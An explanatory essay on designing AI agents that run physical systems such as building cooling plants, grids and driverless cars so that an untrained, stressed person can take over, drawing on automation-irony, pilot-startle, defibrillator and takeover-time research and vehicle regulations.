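# Designing AI agents that run physical systems so that a stressed non-specialist can take over

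## What it means to take over from an AI agent

AI systems now run, or help run, parts of power grids, chemical plants, laboratories, vehicles and cooling systems in large buildings. When one fails, stops or does something wrong, a person has to take over. Engineers and psychologists have studied these handovers for decades in control rooms and cockpits, where the person taking over is a trained operator. The problem changes when the nearest person is a night guard, a firefighter or a technician from another team, with no training on the machine and little time to learn.

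Suppose an AI agent runs the cooling plant of an office building that also houses a server room. It adjusts the pump speeds, the valves and the number of running chillers (the machines that cool the building's water) as demand changes. Shortly after 3 a.m., a temperature sensor starts giving absurd readings and the agent stops issuing commands. One chiller keeps running at its last setting. The building engineer is asleep at home. The only person on site is a security guard, and the panel at the guard's desk is beeping. The guard cannot tell whether the plant is still cooling anything or whether the agent will restart by itself. Pressing the red button on the plant-room wall might fix the problem or make it much worse.

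An *agent* here is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions on a physical system over time without a person approving each one. The guard is a *non-specialist*, someone without training on this particular system. Even a fire officer with twenty years of service is a non-specialist when asked to run a chiller. *Handover* and *takeover* both mean the transfer of control from the agent to the person. The aim is usually to reach a *safe state*, a condition in which people can leave the system for a stated time without harm. The definition includes a time because a cooling plant that is switched off may be safe in itself but eventually ruin the servers that depend on it.

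*Handover legibility* is how well a person who was not following the system can tell, in the time available, what state the system is in, who has control, what will happen if nobody acts, and which action is safe. It depends on the reader as much as on the panel. A screen of valve positions may be clear to the building engineer but useless to the guard.

### The steps of a takeover

A takeover begins with a *trigger*, the event that ends the agent's control or gives a person reason to end it. The agent may have broken down or reached the limit of what it can handle. It may also be running normally by its own measures while a bystander can see that it is doing harm. The guard needs to know whether the agent is still running, because a running agent will keep sending commands and may undo what the guard does. The trigger can come long before anyone notices it. In *Ironies of Automation*, a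 short paper on industrial process control, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that automatic control can hide a failure by compensating for it, so that the trend becomes visible only when it is beyond control.

The next step is the *alert*, when the guard has to recognise a *takeover request*, an automated system's signal that a person should take control. Building panels beep for many reasons, most of them not urgent. The guard needs to know that this message requires action, that they are the person who must act, and roughly how soon.

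*Orientation* means finding out which machines are running, whether things are getting worse, and who or what is in control. The guard must then make a *choice*, which requires knowing what each available action does and what will happen if the guard does nothing. Waiting for the engineer is often reasonable, but to make an informed decision to wait, the guard must first learn how long the present state will hold.

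To take the *action*, the guard must find the control, know whether it works from this panel and for them or needs a password, and know whether the agent has given up control. The guard must then *check* the result, which requires knowing what change to expect and how long it takes to appear. A large volume of water warms and cools slowly, and someone who expects an instant response may press the button again or reverse a correct decision. Bainbridge described the same problem for unpractised plant operators, who find it hard to tell whether a reading means that something is wrong with the plant or only that they misjudged their last adjustment.

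The last step is to return control to the agent. Somebody must know that the original fault is gone, that the agent has accurate information about what people changed in the meantime, and that nobody is still working on the equipment. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) includes this return in its definition of an intervention, in which a person changes the behaviour of an automated process for a while and the automation then resumes. An emergency stop shuts the process down instead, and people hesitate to use it partly because the restart is awkward. Herrmann gives the example of the emergency-braking assistant in trucks, which can brake unnecessarily when a car joins the motorway close in front. Some drivers switch it off at such places and then forget to switch it on again. Herrmann proposes a button that would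 suspend the assistant for a preset time, after which it would come back on and signal that it had done so.

Herrmann also asks that the interface show everyone affected by an intervention how control is divided between person and system before, during and after it. This is probably the chapter's most useful demand for a guard or a fire crew. The automatic return of control suits them less well, because a timer that protects a forgetful truck driver could restart a machine while a firefighter is standing beside it. When non-specialists are on the scene, there is a good case for preventing the agent from resuming control until someone deliberately allows it.

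Herrmann's chapter sorts interventions into six levels by the mental effort they require. The lowest is a simple pause, such as stopping automatic parking until a group of children has passed. The next is taking over the steering, and the highest involves several processes that affect one another. A non-specialist can plausibly manage a pause, but each higher level requires more knowledge of the system. Herrmann derived the levels from a psychological theory of how people plan their actions, without experiments, and reports that nobody has yet built a complete interface of this kind.

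### Out of the loop

People are *out of the loop* when they have not been controlling or following a system and so lack a current picture of it. Bainbridge's paper remains the classic account of why that picture is hard to regain at the moment of takeover. She argues that designers regard human operators as unreliable and so automate as much as possible. Operators are left with the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate, which tend to include the abnormal and difficult cases.

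Automation also takes away the practice a person needs to take over well. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. Physical skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent a long time watching the automation may control the plant like a beginner. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often and learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Yet if a person has to step in, something is probably wrong, and the situation calls for more skill than usual.

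A person taking over also needs to know what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to learn this. Someone who must act at once has to rely on minimal information. Constant monitoring doesn't solve the problem, because even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in training.

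The paper bases its argument on earlier studies and observation of industrial plants, mostly with professional operators in mind; later experiments have measured some of the effects. It applies less directly to the guard, who has no skill to lose. Bainbridge's main remedies, a spell of manual control in each shift or regular practice on a simulator, are also impractical for every guard, cleaner and visiting fire crew. Her advice to engineers is more applicable. The system should shut down automatically when doing so is simple and cheap, and it must respond automatically when a failure unfolds within seconds. She also wrote that automatic systems "should fail obviously", because a gradual decline gives the people nearby no clear sign that something is wrong.

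She also thought it inadequate to expect trained operators to handle unfamiliar events by consulting written procedures alone, since procedures cannot cover everything and the operator has to fill the gaps. If that is true of professionals, a laminated card of instructions will not enable a guard to run a plant. The designer has to reduce the task to a choice among a few actions already known to be safe.

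### Where agents act on physical systems

How often someone has to take over from an AI system depends on how much authority its operators have given it, which varies widely as of late 2026. Some systems only advise, others act once a person has approved, and a growing number act alone. Only systems that act alone are agents in the strict sense, but several of today's agents began as advisers.

In power grid control rooms, AI is still commonly used to advise operators. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, by California's grid operator, CAISO, describes a pilot tool that will only make suggestions, leaving the final decision to operators. Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, a software supplier's account of a 2026 conference panel, reports that CAISO already uses AI each night to analyse more than 500 requests to take equipment out of service in under eight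 minutes. Human reviewers retain authority over the result.

Switzerland's national grid operator has gone further. It must constantly balance generation and consumption, which it does by activating reserves known as control energy. Swissgrid (2026) describes an AI tool that began as decision support. Control-room staff hardly used it, partly because it took too much time, and interns came in to help raise the usage rate. Between January and May 2025, the company turned the tool into an autopilot that now decides which reserves are needed and activates them, while operators regularly check the results.

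A chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, followed a similar path more slowly. Operators at one distillation column of ENEOS Materials, a synthetic rubber maker, used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article that the AI's supplier Yokogawa sponsored, relays an ENEOS manager's account. For six months, operators reviewed the AI's recommendations and entered the accepted settings by hand. Then, starting on January 17, 2022, the AI ran the column by itself for 35 days without a manual takeover. The companies announced its formal adoption in March 2023 (Yokogawa, 2023), and by 2026 it had been in routine operation for more than four years. It works within fixed limits, the plant's ordinary alarms and interlocks stay active, and operators can switch it off.

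That design is careful, and it also illustrates Bainbridge's argument. One round of adjustments every 15 minutes comes to about 35,000 a year if the column runs continuously. The staff no longer make these adjustments, but they could have to resume them with almost no warning if the column returns to conventional control.

Laboratories show the same range. At the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States, an AI system called AutoLabs turns a scientist's goals into instructions for a laboratory robot. This work can otherwise take a scientist and an engineer weeks (PNNL, 2026). Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *Inside AutoLabs*, reported in July that the system still needs an expert in the loop. The A-Lab in Berkeley, which pairs robots with an AI agent to search for new materials, runs through the night. According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science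 keep up?*, a sleeping graduate student receives an alert when something goes wrong and can log in from bed, look through the cameras and try to fix it.

Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the general public in Phoenix in October 2020, and fire crews and police officers have since had to deal with driverless cars at emergency scenes.

Official advice is more cautious than some of this practice. On December 3, 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), other US agencies and partners from six other countries published voluntary guidance titled *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means programmable systems that interact with the physical environment. The definition expressly includes building management and fire control systems, so it covers the guard's cooling plant. CISA and its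 partners advise owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and warn that problems can escalate before operators become aware of them. They also say that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

For takeover, it recommends that owners add ways to bypass or replace a failed AI system to their existing incident procedures, and that every process using AI be able to revert to traditional automation or manual control. Those two fallbacks require very different things of a non-specialist. If the cooling plant reverts to a simple thermostat program, the guard may only have to phone the engineer, but under manual control the guard has to operate the plant. A designer can satisfy both CISA's recommendation that AI systems "fail gracefully" and Bainbridge's advice, which seems to be the opposite, by letting the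 cooling decline gradually while making the alarm unmistakable.

### Why the trained operator is somewhere else

The guidance relies on trained staff. For instance, it recommends that owners teach their teams to check AI output and to keep up their manual skills. But trained staff are often not in the building, and part of the appeal of autonomous control is that they don't have to be.

Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes an experiment in which a team in Idaho adjusted the power of a small reactor at Purdue University in Indiana. At one stage, an AI model was in the control loop and nobody on site moved the control rods by hand. The reactor's own safety systems could override the remote commands throughout. The aim, according to the reactor's associate director in Purdue University's *At Indiana’s only nuclear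 reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments*, is to let staff hundreds or thousands of miles away monitor several reactors at once, which would cut operating and maintenance costs. Fleets of driverless cars depend on similar savings, since a company that had to keep one trained person near each car would save little by removing the driver.

Elsewhere, experienced staff are scarce. VDE (2026), the German electrical engineering association, reports this shortage at many grid operators and presents an AI assistant for control rooms against that background. Night shifts are a weak point even with staff on site. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual.

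Calling the absent expert helps less than one might hope, because the engineer the guard wakes has not been following the system either. Bainbridge observed that a supervisor who is out of practice will be no better able to take over than the person who called. CISA suggests training plant teams to check an AI system's output against other evidence, including human senses. Here the guard has an advantage over anyone on the phone, because a person in the plant room can report whether a pump is turning, a pipe feels cold or there is water on the floor.

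## How stress, surprise and lack of training affect the person taking over

A guard in the plant room can touch a pipe to check whether it is cold, but stress and surprise make the guard less likely to think of doing so while an alarm is sounding and the servers may be overheating. Psychologists have studied stress and surprise mostly in pilots, who have far more training than the guard. An event that confuses a captain with thousands of flying hours will probably confuse someone who has never used the panel.

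### Attention and working memory

In 1959, the psychologist J. A. Easterbrook proposed that emotional arousal reduces the number of cues a person uses, starting with those least central to the task. This can help with a simple task, where the extra cues are only a distraction, but it does harm when the task depends on several sources of information. A guard staring at a flashing temperature may never look at the line below it, which shows that one chiller is still running.

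People can also fixate on a single idea. *Airline Pilots’ Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise* describes how surprised pilots concentrate on confirming a mistaken picture of the situation instead of looking for new information. A guard who decides the cooling has failed will tend to notice whatever supports that belief.

Working memory is the small store that holds what a person is using at the moment, such as a phone number between reading it and dialling it. *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (Chen, Landman and colleagues, 2026) explains that a threat can draw mental resources towards itself and leave less for the task. If so, it is a poor choice to make the guard read instructions at the desk and carry them out from memory in the plant room.

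### Startle and surprise

*The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) summarises a model that distinguishes startle from surprise. *Startle* is a physical reaction to something sudden, intense or threatening, such as a loud alarm, and it impairs thinking and movement by raising stress. *Surprise* is a mismatch between what people expect and what they perceive, and it can arise slowly and quietly.

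In the model, people interpret events through a *frame*, a set of connected knowledge and procedures. When events no longer fit the frame, people have to find another one before they can act sensibly. Finding one takes deliberate effort, which stress makes harder. They may remain confused or settle on a new frame that is also wrong.

Landman and colleagues tested the effect of surprise on 20 airline pilots with an average of about 7,000 flying hours. The pilots first practised recovering from stalls, in which the wings lose much of their lift, in a moving simulator. Each then faced the same stall twice, in varying order. The experimenters told them when one of the stalls would come. Before the other, the pilots believed they were about to judge a sensory illusion, and the stall began while they were looking down at a sickness scale. They had significantly more difficulty following the recovery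 procedure when surprised, although they had practised it in the same session.

The experimenters drew the pilots' eyes away from the instruments only in the surprise condition, so the comparison can't separate the effect of surprise from that of distraction. This matters for the theory but less for the guard, who will usually be both surprised and looking elsewhere. Landman and colleagues also cite earlier simulator studies in which surprised pilots struggled to apply procedures they had learned. Those studies had weaknesses too, such as lacking a control condition, but the finding has recurred often enough for designers to rely on it.

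The evidence on startle is less settled. Chen and colleagues had 26 professional pilots each fly eight short simulated flights, six of which included an event such as an engine failure, a lightning strike or a false stall alarm. While flying, the pilots also listened to spoken numbers and clicked once for odd numbers and twice for even ones. Slower clicking suggested that they had less attention to spare. Pilots took 49 milliseconds longer to respond for each extra point on a five-point scale of how startled they felt. Surprise had no detectable effect on their speed, and neither startle nor surprise had a detectable effect on their accuracy.

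A delay of 49 milliseconds would make no difference at an alarm panel. The type of event had a much larger effect. Pilots rated the lightning strike the most startling, yet they responded about as fast as during a normal take-off. After the engine failure, when they had to keep the aircraft straight by hand, they responded almost half a second more slowly than in a baseline test on the runway and got about three fewer of the ten numbers right. In all three flights that required manual corrections, the slowing lasted for the whole 28 seconds of measurement. Pilots slowed similarly after the false stall alarm, although they had nothing to correct. Chen and colleagues suggest that the persistent noise may have been responsible.

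Researchers disagree about whether startle impairs thinking. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 laboratory experiment by Schwartz and colleagues that found no impairment, and a slight improvement when the mental load was high. Chen and colleagues suggest that volunteers can compensate quickly when they face no real threat and have only one task. This is plausible, but Chen and colleagues did not test it in their own experiment.

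The two pilot experiments also seem to have conflicting results on surprise, but their tasks were very different. Telling odd numbers from even ones requires no new understanding of the situation, while recovering from an unexpected stall does. Surprise is probably most harmful when people have to work out what is happening and choose a response, which is what untrained people are worst at.

### What an expert has that a newcomer lacks

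The building engineer can recognise a failed sensor from the pattern of readings, because a real rise in water temperature would show up in several places. The engineer also knows how the plant looks and sounds on an ordinary night. A loud pump may alarm the guard simply because the guard has never stood next to it. The engineer has started and stopped the chillers often enough to do it with little thought, which leaves attention free for the fault.

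Experience seems to protect people to some extent. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, pilots with more flying hours slowed less on the number task (a correlation of about −0.6). Older pilots also slowed less, and age and flying hours were too closely related for the experiment to separate their effects. Airlines can also prepare crews for the unexpected. Landman, van Oorschot and colleagues (2018), in *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*, studied practice with unpredictable and varied scenarios for this purpose.

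A surprised pilot has to switch to another frame, usually one learned in training. The guard may have no frame for a cooling plant and will borrow one from a more familiar machine. Someone who restarts a frozen computer to fix it may try the same with a chiller, which may then stay off for several minutes while a protective timer runs. A firefighter may cut the power out of habit, because that is often right in a burning building. Such habits are quick and need little working memory, so stress probably makes people rely on them more. This is an inference from the model, and the pilot experiments did not test it.

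### Does more automation make failures worse?

Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people less able to step in. Some researchers go further and claim that the higher the *degree of automation*, the worse people perform when it fails. They call this the *lumberjack effect*, because taller trees fall harder. The degree of automation rises when a system takes over more stages of a job, from gathering information to analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, or when it does more of the work within a stage.

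In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the idea that more automation goes with better routine performance but worse recovery when the automation fails. They cite a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and compared that ranking with how well people performed. On a scale from −1 to +1, the average correlation was +0.51 while the automation worked and −0.34 when it broke down and people had to do the task themselves. However, only nine of the experiments measured recovery, and most of the 18 used students.

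The meta-analysis also suggested that danger is greatest when automation begins to choose actions instead of only analysing the situation. Among experiments that compared the two, the correlation with recovery was −0.90, but only two of those experiments appear to have measured recovery, so the figure is weaker evidence than it looks.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the effect among professionals. Eight licensed crews tested the pressure relief system in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant, with a computer system helping them carry out the procedures. Each crew worked at four degrees of automation, starting with manual operation. While they worked, a valve failed to close. More automation did not worsen the crews' handling of this fault or change their workload, and their measured situation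 awareness (their grasp of what was happening and what would come next) rose.

The crews' own impressions were less favourable. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018), a set of conference slides, reports that operators had more difficulty with the procedures as automation increased. The slides also describe an earlier experiment in another nuclear simulator, in which automated procedures improved routine performance but had no effect on performance after a failure. Most participants in that experiment were engineers who worked alone, not licensed crews.

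Wickens and colleagues objected that the automation in the 2020 study never failed, since the fault was in the valve and the computer system continued to help. A more capable assistant could easily help a crew handle such a fault better, but might still leave them worse off if it failed itself. They also criticised the study for measuring situation awareness by asking operators how important various readings had been. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Their other objections were that eight crews might be too few to reveal a difference, that the study did not measure routine performance, and that it gave too little weight to the operators' ratings.

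Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall* (2020), which added data from two more scenarios and again found no significant effect on response time or task performance. They still warn designers that evidence for the lumberjack effect in complex workplaces is lacking.

The objection about the valve seems the strongest, at least for the problem of takeover, because the guard's agent has stopped issuing commands. But Jamieson and Skraaning are right that experiments with students are weak evidence about licensed crews, so the dispute remains open for trained operators. Their situation awareness probably matters, since *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between situation awareness and task performance.

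The answer would affect the guard less. Designers who accept the lumberjack effect might leave some decisions to people, which could help the building engineer but not a guard who takes no part in running the plant. The guard needs a design that works for someone who has no prior knowledge of the plant.

### The automated external defibrillator

A good example of such a design is the automated external defibrillator (AED), a portable machine that gives an electric shock to a person whose heart has stopped pumping properly. A shock helps only with certain heart rhythms. The rescuer sticks two pads on the patient's chest, and the machine analyses the rhythm so that the rescuer does not have to interpret it. VUMC News' *Study* (2003) explains that the machine then charges to the correct dose and prompts the rescuer either to deliver a shock or to continue resuscitation by hand.

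In 1999, Gundry and colleagues compared schoolchildren with professional emergency staff in a mock cardiac arrest. CBS News reported that the 15 sixth-graders received brief instructions on how to remove the pads and where to place them. According to Clinica's *AEDs (automated external defibrillators) found to be child friendly*, this took one minute. The children took 90 seconds on average to defibrillate, compared with 67 seconds for the paramedics. The 23-second gap is remarkably small, although the children had been taught the one step that requires some skill.

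*Minimal instructions improve the performance of laypersons*, a later study, reports that 226 of 236 participants (95.8%) delivered a shock with a defibrillator without any instruction. Some used a semi-automatic model, on which the user presses a button to give the shock, and others used a fully automatic one. With both types, participants delivered the first shock significantly faster after a 15-minute theory lesson.

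People can deliver a shock and still make mistakes, above all in placing the pads. *Impact of secondary anterior-posterior defibrillator pad placement on chest compression interruptions* describes a simulation in which even Dutch ambulance teams placed none of the pads beside the breastbone correctly and only 11% of those on the side of the chest. Researchers now often score placement separately from speed. *Effect of patient clothing removal with scissors on time to defibrillation* describes a 2026 trial with lay rescuers in which two investigators judged pad placement from photographs, using anatomical landmarks.

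Small children add another difficulty, because the user must switch the defibrillator to a pediatric mode. In *Impact of different methods to activate the pediatric mode* (Hansen, Løfgren and colleagues, 2022), 90 adults each used one of three devices. Depending on the device, they had to change the electrodes, insert a key or press a button. The defibrillator cannot make every decision for the user, and the placement errors occur in the part of the job the user does by hand.

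The AED probably works so well because it gives the user one task, speaks the steps aloud in order, and withholds the shock when the heart rhythm does not call for one. BestBETs' *The Use of Automatic External Defibrillators in Children* summarises a study of children's heart rhythms in which the device never advised a shock for a rhythm that did not need it. Its only errors were failures to advise a shock that was needed. It recommended one for 96% of recordings of ventricular fibrillation, the chaotic rhythm that AEDs mainly treat, but for only 71% of those showing rapid ventricular tachycardia, another dangerous rhythm.

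These studies tested whole devices, so they cannot show how much each feature contributes. They were also simulations, and treating a manikin in a classroom is less stressful than treating a dying relative.

A cooling plant is harder to protect in this way than an AED, which has only one dangerous action and can determine when to allow it. Stopping a fan may damage the servers, but it is essential if someone's sleeve is caught in the belt, so the designer cannot simply lock the stop button whenever the servers need cooling. A closer match for the plant is a button that starts a complete automatic response, like the one a passenger can press to land a light aircraft with Garmin's Autoland.

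### What the design must provide

The AED studies support giving an untrained defibrillator user a single task and spoken steps, and having the machine block actions it can reliably recognise as harmful. Extending this combination to vehicles and plants is an inference. The benefit of brief instruction has been tested more directly. A building manager could spend 15 minutes showing each new guard the panel, although a lesson given months before an alarm may help less than one given just before a test.

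The research on pilots also supports other requirements, though designers should treat these as well-founded guesses. A takeover should not require continuous manual control, which kept even experienced pilots occupied throughout the period Chen and colleagues measured. The alarm should become quieter once the guard responds to it. The first words the guard reads or hears should correct the most likely wrong belief, for instance by saying that one chiller is still cooling the servers. Everything needed for the first decision should be in one place, so the guard does not have to remember it while walking to another room.

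The argument about habits also implies that designers should find out what people will try first and make that action safe wherever they can, though this requirement has the least experimental support of those given here. A warning label is a weaker remedy, because a person whose attention has narrowed may not read it. The obvious way to find out what people will try first is to watch people who have never seen the system. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has already used novices in experiments on control-room tasks.

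## How much time a takeover needs and how much there is

A guard who can find the right button may still find it too late. Whether a takeover can succeed depends on how long the person needs and how long the situation allows. Researchers have measured human takeovers mostly in cars, where these times are in seconds. A cooling plant usually allows minutes, so the figures don't carry over, but some of the patterns behind them probably do.

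### When a takeover counts as complete

*Takeover time* runs from the takeover request to the person's first deliberate control input. The *time budget* runs from the same request until harm can no longer be avoided or the system gives up control. In driving experiments the budget usually ends at the collision, so it has to include time for the manoeuvre as well as the reaction.

ISO 21959 defines takeover time as the interval from the request to the start of manual driving. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, found that researchers interpret "the start of manual driving" in two ways. Some measure until the driver is physically ready, for instance with both hands back on the wheel. Others measure until the driver makes a deliberate input, usually a steering angle of more than 2 degrees or a brake pedal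 pressed by more than 10%. Liang and colleagues chose the deliberate input, partly because the time drivers take to get physically ready hardly changes from one situation to another. Reaching for the wheel is close to a reflex, and a driver can do it without knowing what is on the road.

Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, gives the example of a car that asks its driver to pause a film and look at the roadworks ahead. The driver glances up and says, "I'm ready," but may have understood the scene or only be complying. Feng considers even the first control input an incomplete measure of readiness, because looking at the road, understanding it and being able to control the car develop at different rates.

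A guard silencing the alarm is like a driver putting a hand on the wheel, in that it shows someone is there and has noticed. For a plant, the useful measurement of takeover time ends when the guard takes an action that helps.

### Fast reactions and poor takeovers

The thresholds of 2 degrees and 10% go back to an early experiment that Gold, Damböck and colleagues published in 2013 as *Take over!*. They put 32 BMW employees in a moving simulator that drove itself along a three-lane motorway at 120 km/h. They told the participants that the system was flawless and needed no watching, and gave them a visually demanding task on a screen. A vehicle in front hid a crash in their lane, then swerved aside when the takeover request came. Half the participants had 5 seconds before they would reach the crash, and half had 7. A separate group drove the same route by hand.

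With 5 seconds to take over, participants began to brake after 2.06 seconds on average and to steer after 2.27. With 7 seconds, the averages rose to 3.10 and 3.65. Participants who had more time used much of it before braking or steering.

Their driving was rough in both cases. Peak acceleration, a measure of how violently they braked or swerved, averaged 6.8 m/s² in the 5-second group, compared with 2.9 among manual drivers facing the same crash at the same distance. In the 7-second group, it was 5.7 compared with 1.8. Only a minority looked over their shoulder before changing lanes, so a car in the blind spot could have caused a second accident. Three people in the 5-second group stopped completely or swerved onto the hard shoulder unnecessarily. The analysis covered only 28 automated drives and 13 manual ones, so the ratios are imprecise, but the gap between automated and manual drivers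 is large.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) later collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

That range is easier to understand with a distinction that Zhang and colleagues borrow from braking research, between how fast drivers *can* respond and how fast they *want* to. Drivers who have time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seats first. Within single experiments, a longer time budget raised the average takeover time by 1.35 seconds. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) cites earlier meta-analyses in which each extra second of warning added 0.2 to 0.3 seconds. Each extra second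 therefore still leaves the driver at least 0.7 seconds more after taking over, so earlier warnings are worth giving. The 2.72-second figure is an average over very different experiments and cannot serve as a standard for how long people need.

### What slows people down

Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, which is the best evidence available on what causes delay.

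| Condition | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed before the request | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
| Visual task with the hands free | +0.29 s |
| Request that the driver could anticipate | −0.54 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a purely visual request | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and the type of signal each come from five or fewer studies. The result for handheld devices has broader support, although Gold and colleagues found no significant difference between people who held the tablet and those who used a screen in the centre console. Age had no consistent effect.

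Traffic probably slows takeovers because drivers have to look around and decide what other drivers will do. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues, included in a review by Liang and colleagues, young drivers with nothing else to do took over after 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. A phone conversation added less than 0.4 seconds at any traffic density.

Fatigue is harder to assess. Zhang and colleagues could not analyse drowsiness because many studies did not record it, and closed eyes are only a rough proxy. Liang and colleagues point out that long, monotonous monitoring can tire people without making them sleepy. A guard at 3 a.m. may well be both tired and sleepy.

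Most of the other conditions are also worse for the guard than for the drivers in these experiments. The alarm is unexpected, and this is likely to be the guard's first takeover, whereas 92 of the 129 driving studies tested the same people under several conditions, so many of those drivers had practised by the later measurements. The drivers also knew how to drive, while the guard has to find out what the machine does before choosing an action, and no number in the driving literature includes that step.

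### The slow tail

Most people take over fairly quickly, but a few take much longer. Because takeover times can't be less than zero, their distribution has a long tail on the slow side. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues note in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet* that designing for the average driver leaves out a large part of the driving population. In one experiment without time pressure, drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over.

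Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the average takeover time and the spread around it, so conditions that slow people down also tend to make their times vary more. But they warn against using their results to decide what time budget is safe, because accidents come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep. The published averages also leave out participants who never responded, which makes people look faster than they were.

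Almost all of this evidence comes from simulators; only five of the 129 studies used real cars. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers in four manufacturers' test cars, less than half the figure from the meta-analysis. Test cars usually carry trained drivers whose job is to watch for trouble, so this average doesn't show that ordinary drivers are quicker on the road.

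When a car is closing in on the vehicle ahead, the danger often keeps growing after the driver takes over. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers in ordinary traffic by 364 drivers of cars that steer and control their speed under the driver's supervision. They examined 2,031 cases in which the car was closing in on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of them, the smallest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before it. When the driver braked, the danger peaked on average about 1.2 seconds after the switch. This is partly because a car that is closing in needs time to slow down. But these drivers were supposed to be watching the road, and in about two-thirds of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, they had started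 to act before the automation disengaged.

Researchers most often test a time budget of 7 seconds for distracted drivers, but the studies that Liang and colleagues compare recommend from 5 to 15 seconds. They disagree partly because of speed. One study found 7 seconds too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long each driver will need and add a buffer. In the studies they compare, the recommended budget exceeded the average takeover time by 6 seconds, more than twice the takeover time itself.

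That buffer may be too small. In eight of the eleven studies that Liang and colleagues compared, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested, so the experiments could not show whether more time would have helped. Liang and colleagues also hypothesize that very early requests do harm because drivers may dismiss them as false alarms. They say this still needs to be measured, but it is plausible for a guard whose panel beeps several times a night.

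### What the car must do if nobody responds

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) governs cars that keep their lane and control their speed on motorways without the driver's supervision. The original version, which took effect on 22 January 2021 according to the United Nations treaty record, limited them to 60 km/h. The version in force since 4 January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h.

The regulation sets no single time budget, but the car must issue its takeover request (a *transition demand*) early enough for a safe transition. If the event is known in advance, such as the end of the motorway section, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before that point if the driver doesn't respond. If the event is unexpected, the request must come as soon as the car detects the problem. The car keeps driving in the meantime. The warning must escalate within 4 seconds and, if the car is still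 moving, include a vibration or another signal the driver can feel.

If the driver does not respond to a takeover request, the car performs a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, in which it stops with its hazard lights on. It must wait at least 10 seconds after the request before starting the manoeuvre, unless the car or its automation has a severe failure. It should normally brake no harder than 4 m/s², and once stopped it must not move off again without manual input.

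A car that holds 130 km/h for 10 seconds after requesting a takeover covers about 360 metres. Braking to a stop at 4 m/s² then takes another 9 seconds and 160 metres. Unless it slows down earlier, the automation must therefore be able to drive safely for roughly 19 seconds and half a kilometre after the request.

Under the regulation, taking hold of the wheel during a transition demand switches the automation off only if the car also confirms that the driver is attentive, for example by checking that the driver is looking at the road. A driver who is holding the wheel can also override the system by steering or braking. Even before a transition demand, the car must keep checking that someone is available, and it issues a demand if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second. Building systems generally have no such check, and the guard may be on a round on the fourth floor when the alarm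 sounds.

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted a broader rule, the first international regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers will have to support their safety claims with a *safety case*, a structured argument backed by evidence. GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules, lists it as Regulation 185, covering buses and trucks as well as cars. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, the new framework separates systems that rely on a person as a fallback from those that do not. If that person fails to respond, the vehicle must reduce the risk by itself. The United Nations (2026) sent the text to member states on 30 July. Regulation 157 took effect six months after the equivalent notice, and on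 the same timetable Regulation 185 would take effect at the end of January 2027.

### How nuclear plants allow for slow operators

In several countries, including Germany, designers of nuclear plants traditionally don't rely on any operator action during the first 30 minutes of an accident. Automatic systems have to keep the plant safe until then, even though a trained crew is in the control room and will probably act sooner. The half hour deliberately allows time for confusion, misdiagnosis and correction, so it is a poor guide to how fast a good crew can work.

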